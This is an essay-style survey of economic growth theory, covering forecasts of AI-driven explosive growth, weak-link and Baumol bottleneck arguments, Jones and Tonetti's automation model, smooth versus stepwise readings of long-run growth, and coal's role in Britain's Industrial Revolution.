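They also consider bottlenecks that nobody has identified yet. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the first farms, and one new bottleneck appeared along the way, when population stopped responding to output. From this they estimate a 40% chance that another would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They then lower the figure, because the returns to labour and capital together look well above what an explosion requires. An estimate based on a single past bottleneck is very rough, but it suggests that a new one would not be very surprising.

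If each of the five unlikely objections had a 15% chance of being decisive, and they were independent, at least one would succeed about 56% of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because very capable AI would help people get around many obstacles at once, while weak AI would leave most of them in place. They conclude that if AI can do nearly all the work people do, including the last and most difficult tasks, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable.

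## The bottleneck account: growth as limited by the slowest inputs

The case for explosive growth depends on machines doing even the last and most difficult tasks. Defenders of the bottleneck account think those tasks will limit how fast the economy grows. A hospital needs scans, surgeons, clean sheets and someone to sit with frightened patients, so a machine that reads scans a thousand times faster does little for a patient waiting for a bed. Economists call a necessary task a weak link when its slow improvement limits total output, however much the other tasks improve.

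### The O-ring theory

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch because cold weather had stiffened its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. Seven people died, and no other part of the shuttle could make up for the failed seal. Kremer named a theory of economic development after the seals in 1993, the same year as his paper on population. In his model a product needs n steps, and each worker has a quality q between 0 and 1, the fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's step. The value of the finished product is proportional to

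q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If ten workers each have a quality of 0.99, the product keeps 90% of its value, but if each has a quality of 0.90, it keeps 35%. Workers who are 9% worse at each step produce about 61% less. A good worker adds the most value when working with other good workers, so skilled people gather in the same firms and countries, and wages differ more than skills do.

Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, used a similar argument to explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. He added that firms supply each other, so problems at one firm spread to others. Power cuts slow steelworks, for example, and a shortage of steel delays the building of new power stations.

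The bottleneck idea also applies to growth over time. According to Jones, a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol worked out in the 1960s what happens to prices and jobs when productivity rises in some kinds of work but not in others. His best-known example was performing a string quartet, which takes four players as long today as it did in Beethoven's time.

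Suppose a country produces only cars and concerts, always in equal numbers, and each takes 100 hours of work. A car and a concert together take 200 hours. If car factories double their productivity, the pair takes 150 hours, and the country can produce a third more of both. The next doubling cuts the total to 125 hours and adds 20%, and the one after that adds 11%. Even if cars took no work, the pair would still take 100 hours, so faster car production alone could at most double output.

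Musicians' wages have to keep up with car workers' wages, or nobody would play. Each time factory productivity doubles, the price of a concert therefore doubles relative to that of a car. Over two doublings, the share of workers who are musicians rises from a half to two-thirds, then to four-fifths. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The slow sector takes up a growing share of the economy, and total growth falls towards that sector's growth rate. The example assumes an elasticity of substitution of zero, but the same thing happens more gradually at any elasticity below 1.

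In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found the opposite side of the effect in computers, whose share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers got cheaper faster than firms found uses for them, as an elasticity below 1 would predict. This is good evidence about the tasks computers have done so far, but if AI spreads to new tasks faster than computing gets cheaper, the share should start to rise again.

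### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, ask how much richer people would be if software became free and unlimited. Call the quantity of software S, and everything else that goes into output R. When σ is one-half, ρ in the CES formula is −1, and the formula (leaving out A) becomes

1/Y = a/S + (1 − a)/R

Software's share of income, s, is the first term on the right divided by the total, 1/Y. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so the other term must be 98% of the total:

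(1 − a)/R = 0.98/Y

If software becomes unlimited, a/S falls to zero and only the other term is left. The new level of output, Y′, is then given by

1/Y′ = 0.98/Y, so Y′/Y = 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02

Unlimited software makes the country about 2% richer. For any elasticity below 1, the same steps give

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula also works for larger parts of the economy. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer.

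| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The gain from unlimited software is small at any elasticity that economists usually consider, but the gain from unlimited cognitive work is not. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. They point to estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because part of the measured substitution comes from firms automating whole tasks. Other modellers choose higher values. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth typically use 0.5 to 0.67, and *GATE* uses 0.61. Raising the elasticity from 0.3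 to 0.61 makes the gain from unlimited cognitive work more than four times as large.

The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so office workers whose jobs disappear produce nothing elsewhere. If they all moved into manual work and did it as well as existing manual workers, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Even that would be less than two decades of growth at the ordinary rate of 2% a year.

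### How much past growth came from automation

To find out how much weak links have mattered, Jones and Tonetti built a model of the American economy since 1950. Output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3. Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite.

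A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. At that moment the firm saves nothing, because the costs are equal. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. This gives

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, along with other changes, such as better or worse allocation of workers and capital.

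To estimate these terms, the two economists needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, which no statistical office records. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimate how far firms had automated each one at dates about a decade apart. For private business as a whole, the average estimate was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These estimates imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

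As machines take over tasks, people can concentrate on the ones that are left. At an elasticity of 0.3, this adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points a year, to the measured productivity of labour. That productivity grew by 2.3% a year, so the baseline for people's own improvement is about −0.1% a year. Capital's share averaged 35% and TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti think this is plausible because they doubt that a college graduate today is much better at inverting matrices without a computer than one in 1950.

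They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines went on improving at the old ones. By 2023, those old tasks would have been so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing. TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%.

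| Sector | Year automation stops | Share of later TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The 87% is very uncertain. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning TFP would have shrunk without automation. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and almost all TFP growth came from the baseline. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of their online talk, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half in February 2026, a month before the version with the 87%.

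The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly if firms had stopped finding new uses for them. Lost sales would probably have slowed research, so this assumption may make the estimate too low.

### Simulating the future

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to simulate the coming decades. This version includes the feedback loop between output and research, and machines take over tasks in both. They set β at 3, Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy. They leave open whether machines can eventually do every task, and also run a simulation in which 3% of tasks always need people.

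In one simulation, AI continues past patterns, with machines still improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under steady growth. Whether machines can do the last few tasks makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, because those tasks don't yet limit growth.

In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If some essential tasks always need people, growth instead rises for a while, then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their tasks.

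The blow-up date is probably too early even on these assumptions. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, while actual American growth has stayed near 2%. If the switch happened today, the same forty-year path would end in the mid-2060s. Jones's slides from May 2026 have growth of 2.6% instead of the March version's 2.5%, and 13% instead of nearly 10% in 2040 if the whole economy behaves like computing.

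In this model, weak links therefore delay an explosion but do not necessarily prevent one. Jones uses self-driving cars to illustrate how long the delay can be. A driverless car won a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

He also uses weak links to explain why radiologists still have jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of their work.

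### Replies to the weak-link model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks Jones and Tonetti's account of the past is reasonable but doubts it is a good guide to AI. In their model, a new idea improves machines at every task, but real firms would direct their research at whatever was holding them up. Jones himself says weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

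This is a fair criticism of the model, but firms have always had a reason to work on their bottlenecks. Nursing has been expensive for decades, and machines still do little of it. The historical rate of 1.7% a year already includes whatever success such efforts had, so aiming research at bottlenecks speeds up growth only if AI makes that research work better than before. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way this could happen. In its model, machines improve as they gather data and take over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the cost disease, so the share of automated tasks approaches 100% in the very long run, though the paper gives no date.

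Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow when firms invest in them. This could remove much of the main drag in the model, the slow growth of human labour. But machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely once they are good enough at a task. Digital workers add breadth, because one system that can learn many jobs could take over many tasks at about the same time, which in the model means a much faster rate of automation.

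Coey's remaining objection is to the use of numbers from the past seventy years. AI may help scientists search and recombine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. People may also use AI to do bottleneck tasks faster instead of handing the tasks over to it, and the model doesn't allow for this. These doubts are reasonable, but Coey offers no new estimates and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

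Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have affected them much. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

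If he is right about robots, the model predicts explosive growth, so most of the disagreement is about when machines will be able to do physical work. His main evidence is that AI systems can complete increasingly long computer tasks, and he assumes that the trend carries over to physical ones. That assumption is the weakest step, because a program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times a day, while a robot that drops a patient can't simply try again. The elasticity would still matter for inputs that machines can't quickly multiply, and McCluskey himself expects energy to become a bottleneck after 2030.

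### Why forecasts differ

Forecasts of growth with AI range from almost no change to an economy that doubles every couple of years or faster. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is at the low end. Jones and Tonetti report it as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year over the next decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that he combined the share of tasks exposed to AI with estimates of how much it cuts their cost. For example, if AI lowered costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the total gain would be about 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year over ten years. This method, based on Hulten's theorem, is sound for small changes, so the result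 depends almost entirely on how many tasks AI takes over within the decade. Aghion and the economist Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's numbers and got 0.7 percentage points a year.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are already growing explosively, but think economic growth of 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend considering how rich people will be before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

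They list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits soon:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on human care, scarce land or other things that machines can't supply.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
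- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The assumption about spending again concerns Baumol's cost disease, and it is probably the hardest to satisfy. Growth of 30% may not require automated research, though. In the models by Trammell and Korinek and by Erdil and Besiroglu, growth can reach that rate without new ideas if machines that replace workers are cheap enough to build. The five assumptions are also linked, because AI good enough to automate research would probably spread through the economy faster.

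People who work on AI tend to expect more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, as Moll and Imas note. But in Anthropic's own economic scenarios, growth reaches double digits only in the "extreme" case and stays well below 10% in the "modest" and "substantial" ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead.

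| Forecast or scenario | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points added to TFP growth | Decade from 2024 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points added to TFP growth | Decade from 2024 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 2.5% a year | By 2075 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | Next 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Nearly 10% a year | By 2040 |
| Amodei | 10–15% a year | No date given |
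| McCluskey | At least 30% a year | By 2040 |

Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 12%, far above their own baseline.

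## Did growth speed up smoothly or in separate steps?

People who expect AI to bring very fast growth often point out that growth has sped up before. How much that helps their case depends on whether it sped up smoothly or in steps. If a single feedback loop between output, people and ideas drove growth from the first farms onwards, one equation could describe the whole of economic history, and anything that restored the loop should make growth accelerate again. But the growth rate may have jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, and stayed fairly steady in between. Each jump, including any future one, would then need its own explanation.

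### Why the smooth version ends in infinity

The smooth version assumes that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, y:

growth rate of y = s · y^B

When B is 0, growth is exponential, and when B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. In Kremer's equation for population, B is 1.

The equation is easiest to solve by following y^(−B), which shrinks to zero as y grows without limit. Its growth rate is −B times that of y, or −B · s · y^B. Multiplying that rate by y^(−B) gives the change per year, −B · s, which is the same at every size. A number that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero at a definite date, and on that date y is infinite. Starting from size y₀,

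years left = y₀^(−B) / (B · s) = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Suppose B is 1 and an economy is growing by 1% a year. In the model, it reaches infinite size in 100 years. It doubles after 50 years, and by then it is growing by 2% a year. The next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. If B is 0.5, the same economy takes 200 years to reach infinite size.

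In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population between 400 and 1958. Their curve had a B of about 1 and reached an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska report in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) that the curve fits about 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that population has departed from it over the last six decades. Korotayev argues in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* that GWP followed a similar curve until the 1970s, one that corresponds to a B of 0.5.

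### Roodman's model of the last 12,000 years

The most careful test of the smooth version is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. He used a gross world product series that starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion (4 million people times $400 each) and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He took population before 1500 from McEvedy and Jones's atlas and incomes mainly from Maddison. For dates without an income estimate, he assumed income and population rose together.

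Roodman explains the loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and technology doubles what each one produces. The larger output funds four times the investment, so each input grows from 2 units to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36.

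A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so he let chance disturb growth at every moment, using mathematics that economists developed to price financial options. In his model, a plague also slows growth afterwards, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. When he ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE twenty times, one simulated economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE.

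His estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by a little under half. Starting from GWP in 2019, the median blow-up date is 2047, give or take 16 years. If the equation is right, which is disputed, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), reports median dates between 2041 and 2073 for other versions that start the series a million years ago or use annual data after 1950. Raising or lowering all the early figures, in line with HYDE's margins of error, moves the date only to 2043 or 2050. This is a mild test, because errors that vary from one date to the next distort growth rates more than errors in the same direction.

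The fit also implies a value for β, Jones's measure of how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, of about 0.8 over the last 12,000 years. When Roodman adapted Bloom and colleagues' method to match his model, he got a β of 4.0 from American data since 1930.

Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is a weak test, because he had fitted the model to the same data. For a harder test, he fitted it only to the data before each date and then predicted the next figure. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and in 1870 and 1913 it was above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, high and low figures would be scattered at random.

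The model does even worse with output per person. Fitted to that series, its median simulation explodes around 6800 BCE. The smooth law therefore describes living standards much less well than total output, which rose and fell with population for most of history.

The equation fails most clearly on recent growth. With Roodman's parameters, it gives growth of about 7% in 2019, but GWP grew by 2.9%. If the loop restarted from the actual rate, with B still at 0.55, the formula for the years left would put the blow-up in the early 2080s instead of the 2040s.

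Roodman thinks a model that predicts infinite output leaves out something that starts to matter as the economy grows. In one simulation, he added natural resources that production uses up, and output took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run path of the economy is unstable and could turn sharply up or down.

### Hanson's three modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the same history as a series of steps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he started with De Long's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures and extended the series back to 2 million BCE. He then treated the economy as a combination of sectors, each growing at its own constant rate.

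A new sector can grow quickly for a long time before it noticeably raises total growth. Suppose farm output is 100 and doubles every 900 years, while industrial output is 1 and doubles every 15 years. Total output grows by about 0.1% a year at first. After about a century the two sectors are the same size, and total output is growing by more than 2% a year, though neither sector has sped up. Hanson suggests that science may have been such a sector. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double.

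He tried two ways of combining the sectors. One adds them together. The other, which he prefers, uses a CES formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, CES version | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed mode, from 1730 | not needed | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
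| Next mode, if past ratios hold | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 18 days to 4 years |

The estimates for the next mode come from assuming that it will outpace industry by the same factor by which earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. In the CES version, that factor is between about 140 and 250. The resulting range of doubling times, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, is misleadingly narrow because it rests on only three ratios, one of which compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) concludes only that the data weakly suggest a doubling time measured in days within the next century.

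Hanson's curves miss the data by less than 2% on average, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola. But four exponential terms have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so his curves should fit more closely. His preferred version also fits recent decades badly. It has the industrial mode doubling every 6.3 years, which is growth of nearly 12% a year, and overtaking the older modes around 2020. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

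### What is left without the early figures

Kremer's and Roodman's models both depend on estimates of ancient population that are little better than guesses. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Guinnane (2023) raises serious doubts about any statistical result that relies on McEvedy and Jones's population estimates, as both models' results do.

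Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. When he fitted the smooth equation to population before 1700, his estimate of B lay roughly between −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 and includes 0, which would mean steady exponential growth. Roodman's 0.55 is just outside it. Garfinkel gives this result little weight because the data are so poor.

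He also looked at archaeological evidence that economists had mostly ignored. A larger population leaves more charcoal, bones and rubbish, so archaeologists can use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each century as a rough guide to population size. In several regions these counts rise sharply within a particular millennium, which the archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming. This pattern looks more like a local step than a smooth acceleration.

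Other radiocarbon work is hard to fit with either view. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as forager societies in North America at the time. If so, farming didn't speed up growth at first, which is a problem for Hanson's farming mode. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series are useless for choosing between the two views.

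### The replies to Garfinkel

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel's post, agrees that the figures for the first 1,500 years CE are probably too poor to use. He showed that one bad estimate can determine whether growth appears to have sped up before 1700. On the usual estimates, GWP rose about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have risen 13,000-fold, which would leave only about 15,000 people alive in 10,000 BCE. That is implausibly few, so growth must have sped up at some point between the first farms and 1700. But if GWP in the year 1 was higher than people think, and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise. Roodman's series has a 49-fold rise, and the error in the ancient figures could easily cover the difference.

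Christiano still prefers the smooth version. He argues that it has fewer adjustable parameters and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the only period with fairly good data. He also thinks radiocarbon counts are unreliable when people change how they live, because people who live differently leave different things behind.

Garfinkel replies that growth seems to have worked differently in each era. Foragers could not accumulate much, farmers grew richer by clearing land and improving crops, and industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. Christiano answers that if growth had many causes, a sudden jump is less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thinks the causes may have triggered one another, as some accounts of the industrial take-off claim. He adds that the rise in population after 1500 was partly a one-time event, because potatoes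 and maize had just arrived from the Americas.

Garfinkel has good reason to doubt the data, but his doubts weaken the case for steps as much as the case for a smooth curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. Christiano's argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks, because the simple equation also fails to fit the last two centuries, where the data are best.

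The choice between smooth growth and separate steps also matters less for forecasts than it first seems. In the same discussion, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, but pointed out that Hanson's steps also lead to something like an explosion, because each is far faster than the last. Garfinkel agrees that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is probably above 50%. But that estimate has no date attached, and the next jump could be a thousand years away, so it is little help in forecasting growth this century.

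### The slowdown since the 1960s

Both versions fit the last sixty years poorly. The table compares actual growth with the growth Roodman's fitted equation implies for the start of each period. The rates come from his data, and output per person is in 1990 dollars.

| Period | Growth implied by the equation | Actual GWP growth | Population growth | Growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
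| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The usual explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is the demographic transition, which broke the link between output and population. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. The transition explains the end of the acceleration, but only part of why growth fell. GWP growth dropped by about 1.5 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s, and slower population growth accounts for about 0.8 of that. Much of the rest probably reflects the end of the post-war boom, when Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States.

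Defenders of the smooth version can therefore argue that the law still stands but one of its conditions stopped holding. Machines that do research might restore that condition. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the law harder to test, because any future slowdown could also be explained by a missing condition.

World output was growing by around 6% a year in 1965. It has doubled about three times since then and now grows by about 3.5% a year. The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks this slowdown may be permanent. A comment on Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* makes the same argument, calling the slowdown apparently unprecedented and suggesting that the fastest growth in history may already be over.

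Long slowdowns, measured in years, have happened before. In Roodman's series, GWP grew about 0.13% a year in the thousand years before the year 1 and only about 0.04% a year in the thousand years after, so output didn't double during that slowdown. If growth depends on the size of the economy, slowdowns should be measured in doublings of output, and by that measure the present one is by far the longest on record.

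But the starting date exaggerates the decline. The mid-1960s were close to the peak of the fastest boom on record, and growth has not fallen steadily since. It was lowest in the 1980s and 1990s and then recovered, mainly because China and other poor countries were catching up. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Vinding's argument is a good reason not to expect acceleration by default, but it can't rule out acceleration from a new cause such as AI.

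### What better data could settle

Better population figures for the years before 1500 could show which of the two histories is right. If B was 0.55 and GWP rose 49-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, the underlying growth rate should have risen more than eightfold over that period. If farming was a single mode, the rate should have changed little once most people farmed. The test would need independent estimates for several dates, each with a margin of error much smaller than the 75% that HYDE allows for the year 1. Radiocarbon counts might provide them if archaeologists could correct for remains that have rotted away and for changes in what people left behind.

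Separate regions would be even more useful, because each would test the same law independently. The Americas were cut off from the Old World until 1492, but Roodman found their population series too short and uncertain to model.

Future growth data will make clear whether the slowdown is permanent. If GWP growth rose above its 1960s average of 5% and stayed there for a decade or two, Vinding's reading would be wrong. Even then, the evidence would favor the smooth law only if growth kept accelerating, since Hanson's model predicts a jump to a new steady rate.

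## Why did sustained growth begin in Britain?

Scholars disagree about growth before 1700, but almost all agree that the lasting acceleration began in Britain with the Industrial Revolution, which textbooks usually date from about 1760. Defenders of every explanation of growth cite Britain as evidence. It had cheap coal, skilled mechanics, secure property and a parliament that limited the king, so its advantages support all the explanations equally well. Comparisons with places that had only some of these advantages are more useful for choosing between them.

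British growth accelerated gradually. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that output grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–1780, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–1873. Much of this growth came from a larger workforce. The estimates imply that output per worker rose by only about 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831 and a little over 1% between 1831 and 1873. An explanation therefore has to cover why growth lasted as well as why it started.

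### Coal and the limits of the land

The historian E. A. Wrigley called Britain before coal an organic economy, meaning one that gets nearly all its energy and materials from plants and the animals that eat them. Warde (2024), in *The organic economy*, estimates that firewood alone supplied about half the energy in pre-industrial Europe. Making iron also took land, because smelters burned charcoal, which is made from wood. Malthus, Adam Smith and David Ricardo all thought the fixed supply of land would eventually stop growth, and Wrigley thought they were right about the economy they knew. Coal removed this limit because a seam holds the plant growth of millions of years, and people can burn it as fast as miners can dig it.

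Wrigley's article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, gives the energy use of England and Wales over three centuries.

| Decade | Total energy (thousand terajoules a year) | Firewood | Coal | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65 | 21 | 7 | 11% |
| 1650–59 | 117 | 22 | 39 | 33% |
| 1700–09 | 169 | 22 | 84 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 231 | 23 | 141 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 517 | 19 | 409 | 79% |
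| 1850–59 | 1,835 | 2 | 1,689 | 92% |

Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal mined in England in 1800 with wood would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country. By the 1850s, England and Wales used roughly 60 million tons of coal a year. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, he estimates that all the plants in England and Wales could have captured energy equal to about 56 million tons of coal a year, and that the practical limit was far lower. Land would also have limited iron production. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution?* reports that charcoal from half the land in Britain could have supported at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. Britain produced 2.5 million tonnes in 1850.

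Wrigley considered coal necessary for the Industrial Revolution but not sufficient. Coal supplied half the country's energy by 1700, and its use per person had doubled about every fifty years since Tudor times. That rate hardly changed when industry took off, so coal use alone can't explain why growth sped up when it did.

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the American historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the most advanced parts of China were as productive as those of Europe until the late eighteenth century. He attributed Europe's earlier industrialisation to two advantages that Britain had. Its coal lay near its busiest regions, while most of China's lay in the north, far from the prosperous southern coast. Colonies in the Americas also supplied cotton, sugar and timber, which Europe had too little land to produce for itself.

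### What cheap coal was worth

Gregory Clark and David Jacks doubt that coal mattered so much. *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* (2004), an early version of their study, looks at the rents that mining companies paid to landowners in north-east England. A landowner who expects the price of coal to rise sharply does better to leave shallow coal underground, so he would demand a high rent to let it be mined. Rents averaged only about 10% of the price at the pit, when they should have been about 42% if miners had been running out of easy coal in the 1740s. Clark and Jacks conclude that mines could have expanded much earlier, and did so in the eighteenth century because customers wanted more coal and could get it from the pits more cheaply.

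Clark and Jacks then asked what would have happened without English coal. If the coal had been in Ireland or the Netherlands, shipping it to England would have cost about 3.9% of GDP. If Europe had had no coal at all, heating homes with Baltic wood would have cost up to another 2% of GDP by the 1860s, and supplying industry at least another 4%. In the published version of 2007, they put the total at no more than 4%. By comparison, they estimated that output per person in the 1860s would have been at least 23% lower without the advances in textiles.

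The calculation for a Europe without coal is the weaker of the two. On Clark and Jacks's own figures, replacing all the coal England used in the 1860s would have taken about 70 million acres of managed woodland, almost three times the country's farmland. They admit that this part of their argument is only suggestive. A low cost also doesn't prove that an input is unimportant, because an abundant input is cheap. Suppose fuel receives 5% of national income and its supply falls by four-fifths. If output is Cobb-Douglas, it falls by about 8%. If the elasticity of substitution is one-half, the CES formula, with output starting at 1, gives

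1/Y′ = 0.05/0.2 + 0.95 = 1.2

so output falls by about 17%. If fuel supply falls by nine-tenths, output falls by 31%. The disagreement with Wrigley is therefore mainly about how much wood ships could have brought from abroad, and at what price.

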